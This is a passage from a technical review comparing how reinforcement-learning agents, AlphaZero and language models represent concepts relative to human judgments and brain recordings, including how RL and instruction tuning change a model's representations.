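Image classification has a clearer advantage in research on Doom, a 3D shooting game, at least in brain areas that represent objects. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues used recordings from macaque monkeys looking at still pictures, so their results are only indirectly relevant to people. The recordings came from individual neurons in two early visual areas, V1 and V2, and two higher ones, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, where different kinds of object become easier to separate.

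The researchers trained six DQN agents on different Doom tasks, such as shooting monsters or navigating a labyrinth, and trained two networks with almost the same architecture to classify images. In V1 and V2, two of the agents predicted the recordings about as well as the better classifier. In V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, both classifiers predicted them better than all six agents.

One would expect this pattern if training on reward didn't lead an agent to distinguish objects that call for the same action. But some of the gap could come from the training images rather than the objective, because the better classifier had learned from textures and natural objects chosen to resemble the pictures in the brain study, while the agents had seen only Doom. The task also made a difference, as an agent that had to defend itself from monsters on all sides predicted V1 and the inferior temporal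 cortex much better than one trained on a simpler shooting task.

### Where agents and people look

Gaze gives a more direct measure of which parts of a game matter to a player. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO agents with expert players in six Atari games. The players' eye movements came from an earlier dataset. During recording, the game ran almost frame by frame, which gave players time to look at everything they considered important.

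An agent has no eyes to track, so the researchers blurred one small part of the screen at a time and measured how much its output changed:

*S*(*i*, *j*) = ½‖π(*I*) − π(*I*ᵢⱼ)‖²

*I* is the original image, *I*ᵢⱼ is the image blurred around position (*i*, *j*), and π is the list of numbers from which the agent calculates its action probabilities. A high value means the agent's choice depends on that part of the screen. The researchers compared these maps with a network's predictions of where people look. They needed predictions because agents get into situations that the expert players never encountered.

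Training made the agents more human-like, raising the average correlation between their maps and predicted human gaze from 0.17 to 0.32. Untrained networks already had about half of the final correlation because they responded to conspicuous objects. For comparison, the gaze predictor's own correlation with real human gaze was 0.56. After training, the agents' maps resembled human gaze more than they resembled maps of movement or of conspicuous colours and edges.

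During training, the match with human gaze rose and fell with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.81. The match also depended on γ, which sets how much later rewards count. It was closest at a γ of 0.9, where a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. At 0.9999, the same reward counts for almost its full value, and an agent playing Breakout responded mainly to the number of lives left instead of the ball. A human player also knows that lives matter but can remember the number without looking at it, so gaze doesn't show everything people are thinking about.

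The comparison also helps explain agents' mistakes. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents' maps were more human-like than usual just before they lost a life, which suggests that the agents had detected the danger but made the wrong move. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like at such moments. When shown a later part of that game, the agents responded to a familiar ladder but missed a new enemy that a person would have looked at.

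These results show that reward can teach an agent to use many of the same parts of the screen as a person, but not that the agent groups objects as a person does. A person might think of a ghost and a skull as similar because both are spooky, while an agent might treat the ghost like a moving wall to avoid.

### Probing for human chess concepts

Chess players have already named concepts, such as king safety, that researchers can look for in a chess program. AlphaZero, one such program, learned by reinforcement learning, playing against itself without studying human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to test whether its network had learned these human concepts.

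A linear probe is a simple regression that predicts a concept from a network's activations:

*ĉ* = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations in one layer for a chess position, and *ĉ* is the predicted value of the concept. The researcher fits *w* and *b* to a set of labelled positions, then tests the probe on other positions. If the predictions are accurate, a linear readout can recover the concept from that layer. Repeating the test for different layers and stages of training shows where and when the information becomes available.

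McGrath and colleagues found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero. Many of the labels came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that gives separate scores for features such as king safety. Although the concepts are human, no people judged positions for the test.

A probe also needs controls, because some concepts are already easy to read from the board. For example, if the input lists which piece stands on each square, a probe can calculate material (the total value of each side's pieces) from the input alone by adding up fixed values. A probe's accuracy on the trained network is informative only if it exceeds the same probe's accuracy on the raw board and on an untrained network.

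In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players might not have. They searched its activations for directions associated with particular move choices, and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed uncommon in human games. Four leading grandmasters then studied positions illustrating these concepts, and all four did better on later puzzles.

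This suggests that some of what AlphaZero had learned was unfamiliar to strong players but that they could understand it. However, four people are a small sample, and players who can learn a concept may not already organise chess positions around it.

A probe can decode a concept while ignoring most of the representation, so successful decoding doesn't show that an agent's similarity structure is human-like. In the simplified agent from the odd-one-out example, a probe could distinguish animals from vehicles perfectly using only the number that represented each object's kind. But that number accounts for 8% of the variation between the objects, and the agent disagreed with people on all four triplets.

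AlphaZero could be similar. Its activations might contain accurate information about king safety, but the distances between them might depend mainly on which side is winning. A strong player might instead group positions by their pawn structure or by the plans available to each side. To find out, researchers would need to ask chess players which positions are most alike and compare their answers with the distances between AlphaZero's activations for those positions, without first fitting a probe.

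## Language models and agents scored against the same human players

Two studies from 2026 score language-based models and RL agents against the same human players. Both use brain scans of 32 people learning unfamiliar video games, recorded for *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023). The language-based models score higher in both studies, but it is much less clear whether their concepts contribute to this.

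### Games made of coloured squares

The games took place on a grid of coloured squares. The players knew that squares of the same colour were the same kind of object, but they had to find out whether each kind was a key, a door or something deadly. In Bait, for example, the player pushes boxes into deadly holes, picks up a key and takes it to a door. In Chase, the player catches fleeing birds, and the carcass of a caught bird turns into a predator if another bird touches it.

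Each person played six games of nine levels each, with 60 seconds per level. A level restarted after a win or a loss, and the next level began when the minute was up, even if the player had never won. Later levels added new objects and rules, so people had to keep learning.

Some of the concepts in these games, such as a carcass that turns into a predator when a bird touches it, would have been new to most people. That makes the recordings promising for studying how concepts form. But the two studies compare models with the players' moves and brain activity, and neither includes players' judgments about which objects were alike.

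### The theory-based agent EMPA

Tomov and colleagues wanted to know whether the brain builds something like a theory of each game. Their main model was EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), which Tsividis and colleagues had introduced in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). EMPA starts with the assumption that the world consists of objects, physics, agents and goals, a division that its designers trace to infancy in people. It then estimates how probable each possible set of rules is, given what has happened so far:

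P(rules | events) ∝ P(events | rules) × P(rules)

If the player walks onto an orange square and the square disappears, any set of rules in which orange squares are solid walls becomes much less probable. EMPA also explores to learn what unfamiliar objects do, and plans by simulating the results of possible moves under the rules that are currently most probable.

EMPA starts with the vocabulary in which the games are written and a simulator that can run them, so it only has to work out which of the possible rules apply. This approach is called theory-based reinforcement learning, although EMPA is not a network that learns from reward.

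Tomov and colleagues found evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents such theories and that prefrontal and visual areas are active in updating them. EMPA's theories also predicted brain activity better than a hidden layer of the model-free agent DDQN did.

However, errors in its code had seriously handicapped DDQN. Botos and colleagues found seven when they reused the code. When the agent explored at random, it only tried two of its six actions, and loading a saved agent left the network that chooses actions with random weights. The researchers corrected the errors, searched through 256 combinations of settings for each game, and trained DDQN again. EMPA still predicted brain activity better than DDQN in 19 of 23 regions. Their reported p-value, below 0.002, is too low because the test treats regions of the same brains as independent. The original ranking probably holds, but both models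 predicted brain activity poorly, with correlations below about 0.01.

### How quickly models work out a game

*Reason to Play*, the study by Botos and colleagues, added the model-based agent EfficientZero and eight LRMs, five from the Qwen3.5 family and three DeepSeek models. At each step, an LRM received a text listing the colour and grid position of every object, the score, and what the player was carrying. It reasoned in writing before choosing a move, and could reread its earlier reasoning on later turns. The prompt contained general hints about grid games but not the rules.

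In one game of Zelda, DeepSeek V3.2 had to work out which object it controlled. It moved up, and the object called DARKBLUE also moved up, so it inferred that it controlled DARKBLUE. Later it died after touching an object called GOLD, and wrote that the name had suggested a treasure. The colour names were meant to be neutral, but the word *gold* has associations that a yellowish square may not have.

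The main behavioural measure was discovery time, the number of steps a player takes before first winning a level. To compare a model's discovery times with people's, the researchers used the earth mover's distance between the logarithms of the two sets of times. With equal numbers of times, sorted from shortest to longest, this is:

distance = (1/*n*) Σ |ln *a*ᵢ − ln *h*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ is the model's *i*th time and *h*ᵢ is the corresponding human time. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its other figures are consistent with the natural logarithm. If so, a distance of 0.28 means the times typically differ by a factor of about 1.3, and a distance of 3.07 means they differ by a factor of about 22.

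| | Distance from human discovery times | Levels solved | Median steps for later wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 75% | 32 |
| LRMs | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | – | 40 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro had the most human-like discovery times and DeepSeek V4-Flash the least human-like among the LRMs. V4-Flash was the only LRM whose discovery times were less human-like than EMPA's.

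The distances make weak models look more human-like than they are, because a level that a model never solves has no discovery time and is left out of the comparison. Qwen3.5-9B solved only 12 of 108 levels, yet its discovery times were closer to people's than EMPA's were, though EMPA solved 104 of 162.

EfficientZero's distance depends on whether its practice on easier levels is counted. The agent trained on three of these, which the researchers designed for each game, before it played the real levels, and the figure of 3.22 includes those steps. An appendix table that appears to leave them out gives EfficientZero a median discovery time of 66 steps in Helper and 31 in Lemmings, compared with 71 and 46 for people. Counting the practice is reasonable because the agent starts with random weights, but an LRM's discovery times don't include its pretraining, which is also a kind of practice.

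The solve rates aren't directly comparable either. People moved on after a minute whatever happened, whereas an LRM had to win a level twice in a row before it could try the next one, so a single hard level could keep it from reaching any later ones. This makes the LRMs look worse than they are. But people played under time pressure, while the game paused for each LRM to reason. The appendix table also gives quite different solve rates, including 54% for EMPA, 47% for DDQN and 80% for EfficientZero. It may leave out levels that a model never reached.

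The better models solved far more levels when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18% of levels instead of 65%, and the largest Qwen model solved 19% instead of 55%.

### Replaying a winning route

A player who has understood a level should win it faster the next time. People did, taking a median of 32 steps for each later win, and EMPA and EfficientZero came close. The LRMs took between 45 and 88 steps, even though most of them found their first win about as quickly as people did.

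Botos and colleagues concluded from the models' written reasoning that the main cause was rigid repetition. On a second attempt, a model often repeated the exact route that had worked before, including any detours. For example, a model that had gone to the door, then to the key and back to the door would do so again, even when it had already described the shorter route in its reasoning. On levels with moving characters, the smaller models also failed to react when a character was in a different place the second time.

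The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all, so it is a weakness of some LRMs rather than a general difference between LRMs and people. But it shows that a model can match human discovery times without using what it has discovered as a person would.

### Predicting the players' brain activity

For the brain comparison, Botos and colleagues replayed the human games to seven of the LRMs, leaving out the largest Qwen model because running it took too much compute. They recorded the activations at the last token of each description, before the model had written anything. They used the hidden layers of DDQN and EfficientZero, and a list of numbers that encoded EMPA's current theory but not its plans.

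The encoding models had good controls. The researchers reduced the large feature sets to the same size, accounted for button presses, timing, and which game and level was being played, and tested the predictions on levels they had not used for fitting. The main results come from 21 of the players. The researchers also tested three Qwen models on the other 11 players and found no significant difference.

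In visual areas, the strongest LRMs reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best RL baseline, EfficientZero, stayed below 0.015. The LRMs also did better in frontal, parietal, motor and striatal areas, but by a smaller margin.

The paper describes the LRMs' lead as an order of magnitude, which is roughly fair, but the ratio isn't very informative because the smaller number is close to zero. In most voxels, the RL agents and EMPA didn't significantly predict brain activity, and even the strongest LRMs explained only about 1% of its variance. *From Interaction to Abstraction* made the order-of-magnitude claim with a single LRM, but it appears to be an earlier version of the same study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

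The researchers also tested three Qwen LRMs with random weights, and the trained versions scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high at predicting brain activity. But the untrained versions did about as well as the trained RL agents. The paper reports no untrained version of DDQN or EfficientZero, so we can't tell whether learning the games made the agents more brain-like. Paugam and colleagues included that control in their Super Mario study and found only a small gain from training.

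Shuffling the order of the activations within a game, level or attempt lowered the LRMs' scores considerably, so the scores depend on what is happening from moment to moment. Cutting each model's record of earlier events to a tenth of its length lowered them only modestly. Changing how much the prompt revealed about the game made little difference, even when the prompt contained the true rules.

That last result is the most important one for concepts. A model that has been told that gold squares kill and green squares are doors has a reason to treat them differently, so we would expect the brain score to change if it depended on the roles of objects. Its stability suggests that it mostly reflects which objects are on the screen and where. Alternatively, the rules might have had little effect on the one token that the researchers recorded. Botos and colleagues conclude that they measured how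 the models represent the current state of the game, not how the models learn or plan.

They also ask why models "trained purely on text" should predict visual cortex so well. They answer that LRMs bring broad knowledge to a new game, as people do, and that language captures much of how people perceive things. They cite evidence that verbal descriptions are a good substitute for human perceptual judgments, and that language activates areas across much of the cortex, including visual ones.

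This may be part of the explanation, but the premise doesn't fit their best model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best in every group of regions, and the Qwen3.5 models are vision-language models, trained on images as well as text. A simpler possibility is that a trained model can combine a list of colours and coordinates into a layout, and the layout affects what the player sees. Using the object positions themselves as predictors would test this, much as the Super Mario research used the console's memory. Neither of the two 2026 studies reports such a test.

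### Models that see the game

*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used the scans of all 32 players but showed the models pictures instead of text. The researchers tested two vision-language models and two action-tuned models, which had further training in operating computer screens. For each two-second scan, they gave a model four frames from the player's game, had it write a response, and recorded its activations at the end of that response.

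The table shows the average correlation across the whole cortex for one model of each type and the two baselines.

| | No prompt | No prompt, reduced to 8 features | With a prompt about the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (vision-language) | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| UI-TARS (action-tuned) | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| EMPA | – | 0.013 | – |
| DDQN | 0.005 | – | – |

EMPA had only eight features, so the middle column gives the fairest comparison. Both models still scored significantly higher than EMPA there, so the number of features can't fully explain the gap.

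The paper also gives averages for only those voxels where the correlation was above 0.05. These are much higher, with DDQN's rising from 0.005 to 0.094, but they are a poor guide because the voxels were chosen by the same score that is being averaged.

The baselines are the weakest part of the study. EMPA's eight features are summaries such as how surprising the last event was, how much the agent's beliefs changed and how much reward it expected. DDQN's features are how often the agent took each action, not its hidden activations. They contain no direct information about what was on the screen, so DDQN's score of 0.005 doesn't measure how it represents a game. In a separate study, Botos and colleagues did use DDQN's hidden layers and also found very low correlations, so better features might not have changed the ranking here.

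Slow changes in brain activity are another concern. The researchers repeated the comparison with EMPA after prewhitening, which removes the part of each measurement that can be predicted from the previous one. EMPA then scored 0.024, and the two models scored between 0.030 and 0.035 depending on the layer. Both models were still ahead, but by at most 0.011, whereas Qwen2.5-VL had led by 0.034 before prewhitening. Their scores were at most 1.5 times EMPA's, down from more than three times.

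In the main text, the models' features change with every scan, but in an appendix they are constant within each level. If the appendix is right, the scores reflect only differences between levels. The researchers also did not account for button presses, and they acknowledge that movement could explain some of the results in motor areas.

### A p-value that doesn't fit

For the comparison between the prompted Qwen2.5-VL and EMPA, Oota and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047. This looks like a borderline result, but it can't be correct if the other published figures are. The mean scores were 0.047 and 0.013, with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.002. In a paired test, the standard error of the difference is:

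SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores across players. The standard error of the difference is largest when ρ is −1, where it equals 0.005 + 0.002, or 0.007. The difference of 0.034 is therefore at least 4.9 standard errors, so with 32 people the p-value is at most about 0.00003. A p-value of 0.047 would require a standard error of about 0.016, more than twice the maximum.

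The mistake could be in the p-value or in the standard errors. The p-value of 0.047 may have been copied by accident from Qwen2.5-VL's score, which is also 0.047, but a second test in the paper gives a similarly weak p-value of 0.033. The prewhitened results have the opposite problem, with a p-value too small for its standard error. One gap of 0.0060 has a standard error of 0.0020, which implies a p-value of about 0.005, but the paper gives 0.0007. The models' lead over EMPA may well be real, but these p-values don't reliably measure the strength of the evidence.

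### What prompts and readouts change

The two main prompts asked the model either to choose an action and justify it, or to analyse the scene step by step and then recommend an action. Both raised the brain scores, especially in frontal, parietal and motor-planning areas. Scrambled text, questions about colours and requests to describe the scene mostly did no better than no prompt.

Botos and colleagues found that prompts hardly mattered, perhaps because they recorded each model's activations before it had written anything. Oota and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the response, where they could reflect whatever the prompt had led the model to write.

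Oota and colleagues then used variance partitioning to test whether the two prompts brought out the same information about the brain. They fitted encoding models with the features from each prompt separately and from both together, and calculated:

unique to action = R²(both) − R²(reasoning)

unique to reasoning = R²(both) − R²(action)

shared = R²(action) + R²(reasoning) − R²(both)

| | Unique to action prompt | Unique to reasoning prompt | Shared |
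|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12.4% | 9.5% | 78.1% |
| UI-TARS | 25.6% | −8.2% | 82.4% |

A negative share means that adding the reasoning features worsened predictions for new recordings. The researchers conclude that training on actions had made the reasoning prompt redundant in UI-TARS, and they found a similar but weaker pattern in a second pair of models.

The percentages are more useful than the absolute values behind them, which are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. For Qwen2.5-VL, the three parts add up to an R² of about 0.045, but the square of its average correlation, 0.047, is only about 0.002. Variation between voxels could make the average R² larger than the square of the average correlation, but a gap this wide would require much more variation than the paper's other averages suggest.

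In a smaller test where Qwen3.5 reasoned before answering, its activations at the last token of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.012 with brain activity, compared with 0.031 at the end of the final answer. Averaging the activations over all of the reasoning gave 0.036. The paper suggests that written reasoning tends to match the brain less well than answers do, but this result depends on using the last token.

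### From brain scores to human-like concepts

These studies don't isolate the effect of learning from text, so they don't establish that it gives language models more human-like concepts than RL agents. All eight LRMs had been further trained to reason, which developers typically do with RL, so they had probably learned from reward as well as text. They also had billions of parameters and extensive earlier training, whereas DDQN had only five layers, three of them convolutional, and had experience only of the game it was playing. In the study by Oota and colleagues, UI-TARS learned to operate screens through SFT and DPO instead of RL, and it still scored higher than EMPA. But neither study compares the same language model with and without RL, or includes an agent trained on a wide range of games.

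Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control for what LRMs learned in pretraining, but argue that every model had some relevant information, since the RL agents trained on the actual levels and EMPA had the games' vocabulary and a simulator. This reasonably defends the comparison of playing ability, where practice on the same levels is a real advantage. It is less convincing for the brain scores, because people come to a game already familiar with keys, doors and predators, and practice on a single game gives an agent little of that knowledge. The researchers argue that such prior knowledge is what makes LRMs resemble human players. That may be true, but the LRMs' advantage would then come from broad experience, which an agent could in principle also gain by learning from reward.

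There is also no noise ceiling, because no two people played the same way. On the first level of Bait, half of the 21 players had made a unique sequence of moves within about four steps. A correlation of 0.10 could therefore be close to the best possible score or far below it. Botos and colleagues point out that their correlations are similar, at least in some regions, to those in a study of people listening to stories. This makes the low values less surprising, but it doesn't show what the best possible score is. The ranking of models within a region is more reliable, because all the models predicted the same noisy recordings.

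The agreement between the two studies is weaker support for the language-based models' lead than it seems, because both used the same 32 people and the same games. The lead holds across different models, inputs and methods of analysis, but the studies can't show whether it would appear with other players or other kinds of game.

Even a clear lead in predicting brain activity would not show that a model groups things as people do. Oota and colleagues used CKA to compare Qwen2.5-VL's activations for 126 game levels under the action prompt and the reasoning prompt. After they subtracted the average activation for each prompt, the similarity was only 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model arranged the levels in almost unrelated ways under the two prompts. Yet both sets of activations predicted brain activity about equally well, with correlations of 0.044 and 0.050, and they mostly explained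 the same variation in it. At most one of these arrangements could closely match the way a player would group the levels, and we can't tell which from the brain scores.

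## What reinforcement learning does to a language model's concept structure

Comparing a language model before and after RL training gives a clearer view of how reward affects its concept structure. Both versions have the same architecture, number of parameters and pretraining, so any real difference in their concept structure must come from the extra training. Comparing a language model with a game-playing agent can't isolate the effect of reward, because the two also differ in data, architecture and size.

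This comparison shows only what reward changes in a network that has already learned from text, not what an agent would learn from reward alone. Developers usually apply SFT, and often DPO, before RL. To measure the effect of RL, researchers therefore need to compare the RL-trained model with the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from just before RL, not with the base model, which has had only pretraining.

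### Instruction tuning in 77 models

The most direct evidence comes from the triplet test that Studdiford and colleagues gave to 77 open models. They scored each model by the Procrustes R² between its map of the 128 concepts and the human map.

Instruction-tuned models matched people better. In a regression that accounted for model family, size and other properties, instruction tuning was the strongest predictor. A tuned model's R² was about 0.13 higher (standard error 0.024) than that of an otherwise similar untuned model. This is a large difference, since the highest score of any open model was 0.492. For the emotion words, the difference was 0.235.

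Some pairs of models differed by much more than the average, and a few tuned models did worse than their base versions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

Tuning also moved items from the same category closer together on the maps and items from different categories further apart. Much of the improvement could therefore come from clearer broad categories, such as animals and food, rather than from finer distinctions within them.

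The "instruction-tuned" models were trained in different ways. The OLMo 2 Instruct models, for example, had been through SFT, DPO and RLVR, while other models in the group had not. The coefficient of 0.13 is an average over these kinds of training, so it is weak evidence about the effect of RL.

### Separating SFT, DPO and RLVR

A few developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of training. Studdiford and colleagues report these scores for four models:

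| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Average | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

They conclude that SFT and DPO improved the match with people, while RLVR had a smaller effect, but they caution that there were too few checkpoints for a systematic analysis.

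The Llama row probably contains a mistake. In the paper's full ranking of models, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B scores 0.358 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 0.424. Tulu 3 is a series of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B is the final version, after RLVR. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's own tuned model, not a later stage of Tulu. The RLVR score should therefore be 0.358, and the base score is missing.

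With this correction, SFT improved the match in all three models that have a base score, and DPO improved it further in all four. RLVR changed the score little in Llama (+0.006) and OLMo 13B (+0.008), but lowered it by 0.116 in OLMo 7B, which lost about two-thirds of what SFT and DPO had added.

A large drop in one of three models isn't enough to show that RLVR sometimes makes concepts less human-like. Researchers could collect new judgments from the same checkpoints to see how much of the drop is noise in the test, but they would have to repeat the training to find out whether the drop depends on a particular run.

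### Better concepts or better answers

The main problem with these scores is that they all come from prompted answers. Tuning teaches a model to answer questions, so it could raise the scores without changing which concepts the model represents as similar.

Suppose a model's concepts would lead it to agree with people on 80% of two-choice questions, but it guesses on half of them because it doesn't follow the instructions. Its agreement would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%, or 65%. If tuning stopped the guessing, agreement would rise to 80% with no change in the concepts.

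Studdiford and colleagues also prompted the two versions differently, adding "Answer:" after the question for base models and using chat formats for tuned models where appropriate. This is a sensible way to get the best from each model, but it means training was not the only difference between the versions.

The base models' scores suggest that scores depend heavily on how well a model answers prompts. Before tuning, Qwen2.5-14B scored more than three times as high as Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family. After tuning, they were only 0.033 apart. It seems unlikely that their concepts differed that much at first and that tuning then made them nearly the same. Linhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in small Llama models, whose prompted answers matched people much less well than their activations did.

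FastText's high score supports this explanation, because the researchers obtained the score directly from the word vectors, without a prompt. Information about which words appear in similar contexts is therefore enough for a good score. A large base model almost certainly has that information, so a very low score probably means that the prompt failed to bring it out.

Answering well isn't enough to make a model's concepts match people's either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Studdiford and colleagues included as an approximate upper limit, has a reported score of 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but several open models with much lower benchmark scores matched people better. We can't tell from this result whether RL made GPT-5.4 less human-like without a checkpoint from before its RL training to compare it with.

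### Testing each checkpoint twice

Researchers can separate better concepts from better answers by scoring every checkpoint on both its prompted answers and its activations:

1. Take all the published checkpoints from one model family, including the one just before RL.
2. Give every checkpoint the same triplets in the same plain-text prompt, with a few worked examples to show the base model the format. Compare the probabilities of the two permitted answers instead of waiting for a written reply. Test the chat format separately.
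3. Feed every checkpoint the same words in the same context, and record the activations at the same token in every layer. Use a separate set of concepts to choose the layer for the main result.
4. Score both the answers and the activations against human judgments. Also compare each checkpoint's activations directly with those of the previous checkpoint.
5. Resample the concepts to estimate the uncertainty in each change, using the same sample for both checkpoints.

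The last step uses the same sample because some concepts are hard for both versions. If *honeypot* lowers both scores by the same amount, it doesn't affect the difference between them.

The two scores can change in different ways:

| Prompted answers | Activations | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| closer to people | no change | the model got better at answering |
| closer to people | closer to people | its concept structure became more human-like |
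| further from people | no change | it interprets or answers the question differently |
| no change | closer to people | its concepts changed, but its answers don't reflect this |

These explanations are uncertain, because a change could occur in a layer or context that the researchers didn't test. An unchanged score also doesn't prove that the activations stayed the same, because they could have become less human-like for some concepts and more human-like for others. This is why the direct comparison between checkpoints is useful.

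Even this procedure doesn't fully isolate the effect of reward, because an RL stage usually introduces new training questions as well as a new objective. Researchers could separate the two by training a second copy of the earlier checkpoint with SFT on correct answers to the same questions.

### How much RL changes the weights

Several studies compare language models before and after RL to measure how much they changed. These studies don't use human judgments, so they can't show whether the models became more human-like.

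Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL updated only 5% to 30% of the parameters in ten models. The seven training algorithms they tested included PPO, which was also used for some of the game-playing agents, and GRPO, a common choice for RLVR that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. They counted DPO as RL, although it doesn't collect a reward.

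*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning left about 70% to 95% of a model's weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only about 5% to 15% unchanged.

Changing a small share of the weights can still have a large effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% is 350 million. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread across nearly all of the model's weight matrices and were almost full-rank, so they weren't confined to a few directions. The measured share also depends on how large a change must be to count as an update. These results make it plausible that RL preserves most of a model's concept structure, but testing this requires measuring the model's activations.

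### How much RL changes the activations

*RL's Razor* (2025) compared the activations of tuned models with those of their base models on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task. It used CKNNA, a version of CKA that focuses on each item's nearest neighbours. After RL, similarity to the base model was 0.94. SFT models performed comparably on the new task, but their activations moved much further from the base model.

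*PRISM* (2026) found even less change. It used linear CKA to compare the activations of three models before and after RL, and every value was above 0.998 for all three kinds of input. The same measure did detect changes from mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and the final tuning, and the size of those changes depended on the model and the input.

A CKA of 0.998 between the versions of a model before and after RL limits how much its match with people can change. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and 0.998 corresponds to 3.6°. If the model's CKA with human data was 0.60 before RL, an angle of 53.1°, that angle can change by at most 3.6°, so the CKA afterwards must be between 0.55 and 0.65. If the CKA between the two versions were only 0.94, an angle of about 20°, the model's CKA with human data after RL could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.84.

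This limit holds only when all the scores come from the same inputs, and *PRISM* did not test the 128 object names. CKA also depends mainly on the largest differences between inputs, so RL could rearrange the model's representations of a few similar animals without changing the score much.

*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with their base models. It found that the overall arrangement of the activations stayed largely the same, but the arrangement of nearby items changed irreversibly. For concepts, this could mean that animals stay far from vehicles but a lion's closest neighbour changes from a bear to a hyena. A test using random triplets would rarely detect this.

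In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), GRPO training changed the direction in a model's activations that best separated reasoning tasks from memorisation tasks, but the two groups remained almost as easy to separate. The cosine between the directions before and after training averaged only 0.453, an angle of about 63°, which seems at odds with the finding that RL changes little. However, a probe fitted to the new activations could still tell the groups apart with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 99.75% before training.

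Both results could hold if RL mostly rotated the activations, which would leave CKA and the distances between items unchanged. In the paper's similar interpretation, the model encodes the same distinction in a new way. But a good probe score doesn't prove that the distances stayed the same.

### Why SFT moves a model further

Two other studies compare RLVR directly with SFT. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured the angles between the main subspaces of a model's activations before and after tuning. The angles were consistently small for RLVR and considerably larger for SFT. A model can rotate its activations within a subspace without changing these angles, so this result is compatible with the large change of direction reported in *Beyond Fixed Directions*.

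The paper also suggests that RL works in a "lazy regime", in which a linear approximation around the original weights describes the tuned model well:

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ is the tuned weights and *f* is the model's output. In this regime, training changes how the model uses its existing features and creates few new ones.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) studied concepts related to a model's safety and values. The researchers defined each concept's direction as the difference between the model's average activations on positive and negative examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifted several of these directions and made the positive and negative examples harder to separate, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) largely preserved them. Models whose representations changed more also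 tended to change more in behaviour.

The study included a version of SFT with a penalty for moving away from the original model's output probabilities. The results for this version fell between those of ordinary SFT and RLVR. This suggests that RLVR preserves representations partly because it keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's, not only because it uses a reward.

These findings are consistent with the small RLVR effects in Llama and OLMo 13B. They may also explain the drop of 0.116 in OLMo 7B. If RLVR changed that model's activations as little as it did in these studies, the drop probably came from how the model answered the triplets. Scoring the activations of the two OLMo 7B checkpoints would test this directly.

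None of these studies shows that RLHF changes a model's concept structure as little as training on mathematics and code does. Such training may require little change to how a model organizes concepts such as animals and furniture, whereas RLHF covers many kinds of conversation and could require more.

### Brain activity before and after tuning

The brain studies are mostly about supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, compared eight language models with 17 instruction-tuned versions. They fitted encoding models to three sets of fMRI recordings from people reading or listening to text. Instruction tuning improved the prediction of brain activity in all three datasets, by 6.2% on average. It did not similarly improve the prediction of people's reading times.

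The researchers also tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, one on instructions and answers and the other on the same data with the instructions removed. Both copies predicted brain activity better than the original model, but the copy trained with instructions improved more. Its gain therefore came partly from the additional text and partly from learning to follow instructions.

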